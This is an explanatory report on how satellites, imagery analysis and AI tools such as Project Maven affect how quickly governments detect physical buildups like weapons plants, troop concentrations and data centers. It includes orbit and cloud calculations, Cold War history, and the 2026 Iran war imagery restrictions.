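# AI in intelligence analysis and the speed of detecting a physical buildup

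## What has to happen before a physical buildup is detected

Intelligence services watch other countries for physical buildups, such as new weapons plants, missile fields, armies gathering near a border and, in recent years, very large data centers. These take months or years to assemble and leave marks on the ground that satellites can photograph. The detection delay is the time between the first observable sign of a buildup and when a defender knows what it is. Governments have been trying to shorten this delay with AI since at least 2017, when the US Defense Department began Project Maven to sort through drone video with software.

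The delay also matters to an argument about AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some writers' view that the first state or group to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could take over the world. This much power is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A common reply is that such power requires physical things. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and many small decisions before it becomes a weapon. Factories take time to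 build, and other states can see the construction.

A defender who needs a year to find a factory and understand its purpose has a year less to respond, and the delay does more harm the faster the builder grows. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from US production data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. After a year's delay, the defender would then face an economy producing about twice as much. Each day of delay also shortens the warning time, which is the time between detecting the buildup and the point when it is large enough to be decisive.

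### The steps in the delay

Suppose a state decides to build a missile plant in a remote valley. The planning and the first orders for machinery leave nothing for a satellite to photograph, so the detection delay starts later, when bulldozers arrive. From then on several things have to happen in turn:

1. A visible sign appears, such as cleared ground or a new road.
2. A sensor passes over in conditions that allow a usable image.
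3. The data come down to a ground station, and computers turn them into a picture.
4. A person or a program looks at the picture.
5. That person or program notices the change among all the other changes in the day's images.
6. Analysts work out what the site is for, a task known as characterization.
7. The intelligence service accepts the judgment and reports it as its own view.

These steps take very different amounts of time. If the data take two hours to come down, an analyst opens the image ten days later, and characterization then takes six months, software that checks every image instantly would save ten days out of about 190, which would help a defender little. It would help much more if the image would otherwise have sat unopened for a year. The middle steps can also repeat. An analyst who overlooks the clearing in March may get another chance in April, so a missed look delays detection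 at least until the next picture.

People who work with imagery divide the job into their own set of phases, called TCPED. *Accessing RS Data*, a training page from the US disaster agency FEMA, lists them as tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. Tasking means ordering an image of a particular place. The satellite takes the image during collection, and processing turns the raw data into a picture with correct map positions. Exploitation means interpreting the picture, and dissemination means getting the resulting report to whoever needs it. Baber (2018), in *Geospatial Intelligence and National Security*, describes this as the traditional linear version of the process and says many feedback loops have since been added in practice.

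TCPED (tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination) covers only part of the detection delay. It starts when someone has a reason to order collection. If nobody suspects a buildup in a valley, nobody requests imagery of it, and the delay continues even if every phase of TCPED works perfectly elsewhere. TCPED also ends when the report goes out, which may be well before anyone senior believes it.

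### Getting a usable picture

For a site deep inside a closed country, the sensor will usually be on a satellite. Aircraft and drones can circle one spot for hours but have little or no access to hostile airspace, whereas satellites can pass over any country. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018), the common handbook of the US agencies that use imagery, lists the drawbacks of government satellites: they have limited opportunities to collect data, cannot stay over a target, and have many users competing for their time.

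Electro-optical imagery is taken in visible and near-infrared light and looks like a photograph. Its shadows and fine detail help an analyst identify objects. It needs daylight and a clear sky. Thermal infrared sensors, which record heat, can work at night and help show whether a factory or a nuclear facility is running. A clear sky is harder to get than daylight, because cloud typically covers about 67 percent of Earth's surface, according to a NASA estimate reported in UN-SPIDER's *NASA satellites show*, a notice from a United Nations program on space data. Over land, NASA estimates that 30 percent of the sky is completely cloud-free.

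A rough calculation shows what this does to the wait. Let *T* be the revisit interval, the time between two chances to image the same place, and let *p* be the chance that the sky is clear on any one pass. A sign that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 on average for the next pass, and it takes 1/*p* passes on average to get a clear one. The average wait for a usable picture is therefore

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2).

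With *p* at 0.3, that comes to 2.8 days for one pass a day and almost 20 days for one pass a week. The formula assumes that the weather on each pass is independent of the last, which is optimistic because cloud lingers and some regions have long cloudy seasons.

Radar avoids most of this problem. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, illuminates the ground with its own microwave pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. A longer antenna gives a sharper radar image, but no satellite can carry one that is kilometers long. The radar instead sends pulses from many points along its path, and a computer combines the echoes as if a single enormous antenna, the "synthetic aperture," had received them. By comparing radar images, analysts can also detect very small changes in the height of the ground; according to Baber, this has helped find bombs that insurgents had buried beside roads. But a SAR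 image does not look like a photograph, and reading one takes training. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence compares it to an X-ray. Radar also emits energy that the other side can detect, unlike an ordinary optical sensor, which only receives light.

Resolution, commonly measured as the width of ground that one pixel covers, determines how much detail an analyst can see. For WorldView Legion, a group of six commercial satellites launched in 2024 and 2025, Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists a resolution of 34 centimeters when the satellite looks straight down. At that resolution, a truck 2.5 meters wide and 8 meters long fills about 7 by 24 pixels, enough to recognize it as a truck. At 10 meters per pixel, the same truck is smaller than one pixel, but a building site 500 meters across would still be 50 pixels wide. An analyst can therefore detect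 activity in coarse images but needs sharper ones to identify it.

Satellites that take sharper images generally cover less ground. A WorldView Legion satellite, for example, images a strip only 10 kilometers wide. Operators therefore use an alert from a wide-coverage sensor to point a sharper one at the spot, a practice they call tipping and cueing.

### Watching a known site and searching for an unknown one

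How quickly a defender detects a buildup depends heavily on whether it already knows where to look. The defense company L3Harris sells imagery from a fleet of ten satellites that includes WorldView Legion. It advertises up to 15 visits a day over areas in high demand and total coverage of more than 6 million square kilometers a day. Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so even with no clouds and no repeat images, the fleet would need about 25 days to cover it once. In that time, it could photograph a top-priority site more than 350 times but an unknown valley only once.

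An analyst who monitors a known plant also has a baseline, such as how many trucks usually stand in the yard and which roofs were there last month. Change detection, the comparison of images of one place over time, is then fairly easy because most changes at a weapons plant are of interest. In broad-area search, where the defender looks over a large region without knowing where anything is, nearly all changes are unrelated to weapons, such as new barns, shifting rivers and growing towns. There is also too much imagery to look at. At 34 centimeters per pixel, covering 6 million square kilometers produces about 50 trillion pixels every day.

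IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its *SMART* program to work on this problem, with heavy construction as the first test case. On the program's page, IARPA states that manual methods "fail altogether" when analysts must deal with data from past, current and future satellites at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how one country might check another's stock of AI computing power. They preferred tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for data centers, partly because secret ones may be hard to find. That works for a product with few makers and a narrow supply chain, and with some cooperation from the country under scrutiny, but it doesn't work for concrete and steel.

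### False alarms

Precision and recall measure how well a person or program finds things. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that are found. A false alarm is an alert that doesn't correspond to a real event.

Suppose a program detects 90 percent of real weapons sites and raises a false alarm at 1 percent of harmless places. In a region of 10,000 places, 10 of which are real sites, it would on average flag 9 real sites and about 100 harmless places. On a watch list of 100 suspicious places that also contains 10 real sites, it would flag 9 real sites and about 1 harmless place.

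| | Region of 10,000 places | Watch list of 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 10 | 10 |
| Real sites found | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 1 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | about 8% | about 90% |

Both columns describe the same program. Its precision falls sharply in the search because real sites are so rare there that, even if the program wrongly flags only a small share of harmless places, those false alarms far outnumber the real sites. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common real sites were in the test.

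False alarms and missed sites both delay detection. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alert, the 109 alerts from the region take about 18 hours, and a real site may be among the last checked. If the operator makes the program stricter, it might raise only 10 false alarms but find only 6 of the 10 sites, which would raise precision to 38 percent and lower recall to 60 percent. The other four sites can still be found later, since construction continues and the next image will show more of it. Whether that delay is hours or weeks depends on how often the satellites return.

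### Working out the purpose

A defender learns rather little from finding a building. In an example from The National System for Geospatial Intelligence, image recognition is only the start of an analyst's work. The analyst spots two aircraft in an image, recognizes them from experience as belonging to a certain foreign country, and identifies the exact model using published reference works. The analyst then turns to classified reports to learn whether such aircraft have been there before and whether their arrival is related to military or political activity.

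Aircraft are easier to identify than many buildings because their shape shows what they are. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that outsiders can observe the construction and power use of large computing clusters, but he doubts that external signs alone will show whether the computers inside do civilian or military work. Intentions are even harder to determine because, as Baber puts it, imagery gives no access to human thinking.

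So the judgment usually depends on all-source analysis, which combines imagery with intercepted communications, human reports and public information. An intelligence service then also has to wait for an intercept or an informant, and for analysts who weigh the evidence differently to agree. It may have clear images of a site long before it has enough other evidence to commit to a judgment.

### What AI can shorten

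AI most directly affects looking and noticing. A program can go through every image as it arrives, including images of places no analyst would have had time to check. AI can also help with tasking. In *Closed-Loop Satellite Planning and Scheduling for Low-Latency Data Collection*, Dhingra, Kearns and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a version of TCPED with commercial satellites in which automated image analysis triggers automated orders for new images. A suspicious clearing in one image can then lead to a second image without anyone having to read a report and fill in a request.

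AI is less certain to help with characterization. Software can gather old images, shipping records and intercepts far faster than a person can, and it can suggest what a half-built structure resembles, but it cannot supply a fact that no sensor has collected. People decide whether to accept the finding, and they may have good reason to distrust an alert from a system with a record of false alarms.

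Analysis cannot shorten other parts of the delay. Orbits fix the time of the next pass, and a country that wants more passes has to launch more satellites or buy images from someone who has. Bad weather can make an optical image useless, though a good scheduler can switch to radar. The builder sets the pace of construction. In its first weeks, a missile plant may be a rectangle of bare earth that looks the same as the site of a future warehouse or school, and even the best analyst has to wait until something distinctive goes up.

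After a government detects a buildup, it still has to decide what to do and then do it, whether that means diplomacy, sanctions or moving its own forces. This delay is separate from detection and can last months even when the defender has excellent intelligence.

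## From film capsules to satellite constellations

The first American spy satellites took pictures on film, which had to come back to Earth before anyone could look at it. Since then, the time between taking a picture and an analyst's first look at it has fallen from weeks to hours, and sometimes to minutes. Better satellites account for nearly all of this improvement, and much of it came decades before Project Maven.

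### CORONA's film

CORONA, a joint program of the CIA and the US Air Force, flew from 1960 to 1972. A picture reached an analyst in five steps:

1. The camera photographed long strips of ground, and the exposed film wound onto a reel inside a return capsule. The first successful satellite worked for about a day. Later ones worked for two weeks or more, so a picture from early in the mission could spend ten days in orbit.
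2. On command, the satellite released the capsule, and a small rocket slowed it so that it fell out of orbit.
3. A parachute opened, and an airplane trailing hooks caught the capsule in midair over the Pacific, roughly an hour after its release.
4. Aircraft carried the film to the mainland United States, where Eastman Kodak developed and copied it. This usually took a few days.
5. Copies went to photo interpreters in Washington, who examined them on light tables. They could report the most urgent findings within days, but a full reading of one mission took weeks.

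The first recovery of film from space came in August 1960, according to a CIA museum page. That flight covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, according to ASPRS, an American professional society for mapping from images. The earliest pictures showed nothing much smaller than 40 feet across, but the last CORONA camera could pick out objects of 5 to 7 feet, according to *CORONA*, a history page from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites. The NRO later gave each satellite more than one capsule, so it could carry more film and return some of it while the camera was still working.

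Gaps between missions also added to the delay. The United States launched about eight CORONA satellites in 1968, or one every six or seven weeks. If construction began just after one mission ended, a month could pass before the next satellite photographed it, and the film might then spend ten days in orbit and several more in transport and processing. The total delay could reach six weeks.

Pictures that were weeks old were good enough for many targets. CORONA showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic missiles than Americans had feared, which ended talk of a "missile gap." A missile base takes many months to build, so a six-week-old picture still shows most of it, but an army can move to a border in less than six weeks.

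### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The best-known example of film arriving too late is the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party that January and began a program of liberalization, which *The CIA and Strategic Warning* (CIA, 2009) describes as a dramatic change to the country's political, economic and social order. The Soviet Union and its allies invaded on the night of August 20.

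A CORONA satellite with two capsules had gone up on August 7. The first capsule came down around August 17, and its film showed no obvious sign of an invasion. The second came down after the invasion had begun, reportedly with clear pictures of the Soviet preparations. If the satellite could have sent those pictures by radio, analysts might have had them several days before the invasion.

The dates support the story, but it can overstate the film's importance. The Soviet Union had held large military exercises in and around Czechoslovakia that summer, and Western governments knew that its troops were near the border but not whether Moscow would order them in. Pictures of an army ready to invade would have made an invasion look more likely, but the same army could have been there to frighten Dubček into backing down. Getting the film back faster would have shown analysts the final preparations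 sooner, but would not have established their purpose.

According to an article in The Space Review, an online magazine, senior officials did not treat speed as a high priority during the first decade of satellite reconnaissance. Intelligence and military officials often asked for faster pictures, sometimes after events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Six-Day War of 1967 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Meanwhile, supporters of several technical approaches competed for approval. One proposal was to develop the film on board the satellite, scan it and transmit the scan.

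### Sending pictures by radio

The winning design, the KH-11, used electronic detectors instead of film. The United States first launched one in December 1976. The satellite sent its images through a relay satellite to a ground station near Washington, so analysts could see a picture within about an hour of when it was taken. President Jimmy Carter saw some of the first pictures in January 1977, on his first full day in office.

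Film satellites kept flying for years afterward. Space from Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War* describes HEXAGON, a film satellite that photographed very large areas at medium resolution. HEXAGON first launched in 1971, and its twentieth and last launch failed in 1986. The early KH-11 satellites took detailed pictures of small areas. So for about a decade, the United States could get quick pictures of places it already cared about, while much of its search for new sites still depended on film.

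### Many satellites instead of a few

Even with a fast radio link, a satellite can't take images of a site until it passes overhead. Since the 2010s, companies and governments have shortened the wait between passes by launching many small satellites in place of a few large ones.

Planet Labs, an American company, operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of Earth's land once a day. No other commercial operator does this as often, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The daily pictures have pixels about 3 to 5 meters wide. A truck covers only a pixel or two, but a factory hall 100 meters long spans at least 20, and a new one on an empty field is easy to see when someone compares pictures from before and after its construction.

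Planet's satellites photograph the land below them without waiting for an order, so an analyst who first hears of a site today can look back through months of pictures and work out when construction began. Such a record is unusual. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues point out in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* that the pictures of any one place are often few and irregularly spaced, especially at high resolution. They worked on IARPA's SMART program, which began with three sources of imagery and later added Planet's to fill the gaps.

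Other companies sell radar images. ICEYE, from Finland, launched its first satellite in 2018 and has since launched dozens more. Capella Space and Umbra, both American, operate fewer satellites. In their sharpest modes, these satellites can show details of around 25 centimeters in a scene several kilometers across. An operator that spreads its satellites over different orbits can offer a radar image of a chosen place every few hours, by day or night and through cloud.

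Even coarse radar can be useful at a known site. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (Harner, Groener and Pritt, 2020) used images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite that returned to the same track every 12 days. Each pixel was 15 meters wide, so a drilling pad 150 meters across spanned about 10 pixels, and individual trucks were too small to see. The researchers measured the texture of each image, since metal equipment scatters bright pixels over an otherwise dull pad. Three kinds of classifier, trained on 251 images, distinguished busy pads from quiet ones with 94 to 97 percent accuracy. But the test images came from the same five wells as the training images, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. And with 12 days between images, a crew could have arrived, worked for a week and left without appearing in any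 of them.

The US government is building its own constellation. The NRO began launching what it calls its proliferated architecture in May 2024. By the end of 2025 it had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, most of them for this system, and it plans further launches through 2029. The NRO expects the constellation to return to targets more often and deliver data faster. It has not published how many of the satellites carry cameras or radars, or how often they pass over a given place, so outsiders can't calculate the wait between passes as they can for a commercial fleet.

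### How long the wait is now

The average wait for a usable optical picture, *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2), combines a wait for the satellite and a wait for the weather. To separate them, write *R* for the revisit interval *T*, in hours, and *c* for the share of passes lost to cloud, which is 1 − *p*. The average wait is then

*R*/2 + *Rc*/(1 − *c*).

For a daily optical pass over a site with 60 percent cloud, this gives an average wait of 12 hours for the satellite and another 36 hours for clear weather, or two days in total. Radar sees through cloud, so a radar pass every four hours gives an average wait of two hours. Harner and colleagues note that cloud can hide up to 75 percent of optical data in some parts of the world. At that level, the average wait for a clear image from a daily pass rises to three and a half days.

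| Sensor and interval | Share of passes lost to cloud | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Optical, once a week | 60% | 14 days |
| Optical, once a day | 75% | 3.5 days |
| Optical, once a day | 60% | 2 days |
| Radar, every 12 days | 0% | 6 days |
| Radar, every 4 hours | 0% | 2 hours |

Some waits are much longer than the average. At 60 percent cloud, there is about a 5 percent chance that six daily passes in a row will all be cloudy. Such runs are more likely in real weather, because one cloudy day often follows another. If the sky could change only once every three days, the average wait for a clear daily pass would rise from 2 days to 4.4, even though the sky would be clear just as often.

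The picture also has to reach the analyst. Planet's high-resolution images are usually available a few hours after the satellite takes them, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). This adds little to a two-day wait for a daily optical satellite, but for radar that passes every four hours, delivery at a similar speed could take longer than the wait for the satellite. In that case, the operator would gain more from adding ground stations than from adding satellites.

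The difference between two hours and two days matters more when the buildup is fast. It is less than 0.3 percent of the construction time for a weapons plant that takes two years to complete, but more than a quarter of the preparation time for an army that needs a week to get ready.

### Visiting one place and covering the whole Earth

A company that advertises a revisit interval of a few hours usually means that it can photograph a given place that often if a customer orders the images, not that it photographs everywhere that often.

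A high-resolution satellite can reach far more ground than it can photograph in one pass. From 500 kilometers up, a satellite that can tilt 45 degrees to either side can reach any place in a corridor about 1,000 kilometers wide, but if its camera takes a strip 10 kilometers wide, each strip covers only about 1 percent of that corridor. The advertised revisit interval depends on how often the customer's site falls within the corridor, while a site that nobody has asked about is photographed only if it happens to fall within the strip. This is why Vantor, the American operator of the WorldView Legion satellites, can offer up to 15 visits a day to a busy area even though its fleet would need more than three weeks to cover all of Earth's land once.

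This problem is worse for radar. Covering the Earth's land once would take about 6 million images, each 5 kilometers on a side. Radar satellites have wider modes, but these show less detail. Transmitting pulses also uses a lot of power and heats the satellite, so it can run its radar for only part of each orbit. Customers compete for that time, and a request to image an active battlefield usually takes priority over one for an empty valley.

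So the intervals of a few hours in the table are realistic for a place on a watch list. For an unknown site, the realistic interval is usually that of Planet's daily pass at 3 to 5 meters, or of free government imagery, which is coarser and less frequent. Tipping and cueing links the two by adding a site to the high-resolution satellite's watch list after a coarse image shows a change.

### Why satellites do not watch continuously

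In military writing, "persistent surveillance" means watching a place continuously, or often enough to miss nothing important. A drone can do this for hours where it can fly safely. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in around ten minutes. One in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, but it is about 36,000 kilometers up, where a telescope that gives 34-centimeter pixels from 500 kilometers would give pixels of about 24 meters.

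Constellations come closer to persistent coverage by shortening the gaps between passes. How short the gaps need to be depends on how long the activity lasts. Suppose trucks deliver equipment to a site and leave after six hours. A satellite that passes once a day has a 25 percent chance of passing during the delivery, and at 60 percent cloud the chance of a usable picture falls to 10 percent. A radar constellation that passes every four hours will pass at least once while the trucks are there.

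This assumes that the delivery comes at a random time. Planet's daily satellites cross a given place at roughly the same time each morning, so they would have a 40 percent chance of photographing a delivery under way at that time and no chance of photographing one at night. A finished building stays in view for years, so a missed pass delays detection by only a day or two. But a missed delivery may never appear in any image, and it may have been the best evidence of what the building is for.

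### Restrictions on commercial imagery during the 2026 Iran war

These figures apply only if the company releases its pictures. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with attacks on Israel and on US bases in the Gulf. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images to report damage to US bases and to show that a strike on a school, which killed 175 people, had probably come from the United States.

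Planet then began to hold its images back. On March 6 it imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On April 4 it stopped routine releases of images taken since about March 9 and said that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the end of the conflict. The company still released some images case by case. Vantor, the other large American provider, also restricted access but told CJR that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request from Washington.

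In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, covering nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Eli Kener's *250,000 Images Show the Scale of Destruction in Iran* (2026). By then, images from the first day of the hold had been unavailable for almost four months, though before the war they would have been available within hours.

The hold also hid new construction. In July, CNN and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined newly released images of Iranian nuclear sites from June and July. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Iran Has Begun Restoring Its Nuclear Program, Satellite Images Show* (2026), Iran first put temporary covers over holes left by the strikes. Some weeks later, concrete mixers arrived and netting replaced the covers. Some of this work took place while a memorandum between Iran and the United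 States was in force, and CNN asked whether it violated the memorandum. Daily images at a site with 60 percent cloud would have shown the first covers after about two days on average. Outside observers who relied on Planet learned of them weeks later, when the repairs were well advanced.

Some observers used other sources. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public information, mapped damage with free Sentinel-1 radar data. *The Washington Post* checked satellite images that Iran had published against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. It found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. A reporter on the story told CJR that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis. These substitutes worked best where investigators already knew which places to examine. Without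 frequent, detailed images of the whole region, they were much less likely to come across something new.

The case for a delay is that an enemy could use fresh images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to prevent this, and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company, and Iran had its own sources. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* essay, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce said that Chinese and other sellers soon offered pictures of the same places. By November, Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage, and the restrictions had also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon.

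The US government got this result in 2026 with only a request. Militarnyi notes that such requests carry weight because the government is the imaging companies' largest customer. Licenses for American imaging satellites also let the government order a company to withhold pictures for national security, a power known as "shutter control," but CJR reports that it has never formally used it. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp pictures of the country.

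The restrictions did not slow US intelligence agencies, which have their own satellites, but they lengthened the detection delay for journalists, researchers and any government that depends on American companies for its imagery. If the builder were the US government, or a company with similar influence over satellite operators, the observers with the most reason to watch could be the first to lose access. The United States had already temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial imagery that Washington had bought, in 2025, and companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

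## Project Maven and the shortage of analysts

An image shortens the detection delay only if someone looks at it. By the 2010s, the United States was collecting far more imagery than its analysts could view, and in 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven to have software view some of it. Maven is now the US military's best-known AI project. Nearly all of its published results come from targeting, in which soldiers look for familiar objects such as tanks in a place where they are already fighting.

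### More images than people could view

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research group CSIS. In December 2017 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that a team working 24 hours a day could get through only a fraction of one drone's data. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that sometimes as little as 4 percent of drone footage was analyzed. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven at the start, did not consider it feasible to add even 1,000 more analysts, as Trajectory reported in *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*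 (2017).

Satellites posed the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar (now Vantor) told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. In Defense One's 2021 article *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory*, James Crawford, founder of the image-analysis company Orbital Insight, gave an informal estimate that viewing the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts.

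Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, had earlier used the same number with a different meaning. In a June 2017 speech that Breaking Defense (2017) published, he said that the commercial satellite images he expected over the next 20 years would require 8 million analysts. Federal News Network later reported an NGA estimate of 6 million.

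A rough calculation suggests that these estimates are high but not absurd. Maxar's satellites could photograph about 3.8 million square kilometers a day in 2022, according to *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (Wyand, 2022). If the 85 years refer to that area, the analyst would view about 180 square kilometers per working day, or three times the land area of Manhattan. Keeping up with Maxar's images would then take about 31,000 full-time analysts. At the same pace, viewing all of Earth's land every day would take 1.2 million analysts, and including the oceans would take about 4 million.

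All these figures are based on the assumption that someone inspects every image with equal care, which no agency attempts. Analysts open the images that seem most likely to matter, and the rest go into an archive. Cardillo recalled of his years as an analyst that "either a human exploited it, or it didn't get exploited." The harm to detection therefore depends on which images stay unopened. A backlog of images of empty desert does little harm, but one unopened image of a new factory could add months to the delay.

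### How the software finds objects

To build an object detector, people first draw a box around every tank, aircraft or launcher in thousands of images and label each box with the type of object. A neural network then predicts the boxes and labels for the same images, and the training software adjusts the network to reduce its errors. After many rounds, the network can mark similar objects in new images. It also gives each box a score, which is higher when the object closely resembles the labeled examples. Operators choose a minimum score to balance false alarms against missed objects.

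The labeling takes a lot of work. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page describes plans to spend more than $700 million on it.

The detections then go to Maven Smart System, a map-based program from the data company Palantir. Potential targets appear in yellow, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that soldiers must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A person reviews each potential target and accepts or rejects it. The program also lets the user compare the aircraft and weapons within range, order a strike and watch the result.

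Maven Smart System also combines many kinds of data, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts often had to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. His figures are an estimate from memory, but they suggest that gathering data slowed analysts as much as looking at images did. Palantir has since added language models, which can summarize documents and answer questions about the detections.

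A detector finds only the types of object in its labels, and it works best in conditions that resemble its training images. These limits matter a great deal for detecting buildups. In an interview, Manson recalled that Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). The Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its contractors retrain the models overnight. But by then the Russian army had spent months assembling in plain view, and the team knew exactly what it wanted the models to find.

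### From drone video to a permanent program

Maven began with a demonstration, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017, and by the end of the year the team had sent algorithms to special operations forces in Somalia.

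Google was an early partner, but in 2018 it decided not to renew its contract after employees protested against military work. Cukor had wanted Google to build a kind of Google Earth for war, and he took the idea to Palantir instead. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the resulting program for targeting in 2020, and around the same time the Maven team began training models on satellite photographs as well as drone video.

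In 2022 the Pentagon split the project. NGA took the computer vision, now called NGA Maven, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took charge of Maven Smart System. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record is permanent and has its own place in the budget. His memo also moved all oversight of the system to the AI office.

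By then its use was growing quickly. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A larger Marine Corps license took effect on October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO had bought its own version in 2025, and by the end of November 2026 Poland had signed a contract too (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

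### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Officials quote this figure more often than any other. Many in the military regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US history. The 18th Airborne Corps started the exercise series in 2020. Soldiers practice the whole targeting process: they find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out any they cannot lawfully strike, and assign the rest to firing units. Each round starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets.

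Probasco's evidence comes mainly from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, along with a visit to one development exercise. Nobody ran the two cells side by side. One worked in a real war, and the other worked on a training range with communications and sensors that were 20 years newer. Some of the labor saving also came from ordinary software rather than AI, because Maven Smart System gave Army units direct access to satellite data and replaced a manual chain of requests and approvals. The comparison is still good evidence that a small team with modern tools can handle a large volume of targets.

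Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, said that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer told Manson that he approved the algorithm's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

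### How accurate the detections are

In the best-known accuracy test, human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Many readers saw these figures in DeepLearning.AI's summary, which credits a Bloomberg article from February 29, 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces part of that article. DeepLearning.AI doesn't give the number of images in the test or the rate of false alarms, but it notes that the training data emphasized deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere.

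In Maven's first trials in 2017, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week of updates, according to a news report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted. But according to Manson's later account of the same period, the operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it improved, more than half of its detections were wrong. It was sometimes useful. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human viewer had missed.

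The models have presumably improved since 2024. On its page, NGA credits Maven with helping to raise accuracy to human level or beyond, but it gives no test results there.

### Targets in the Iran war

During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from Maven Smart System. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Verge says it was nearly twice the size of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The 2003 comparison is easier to check because it refers to an actual attack.

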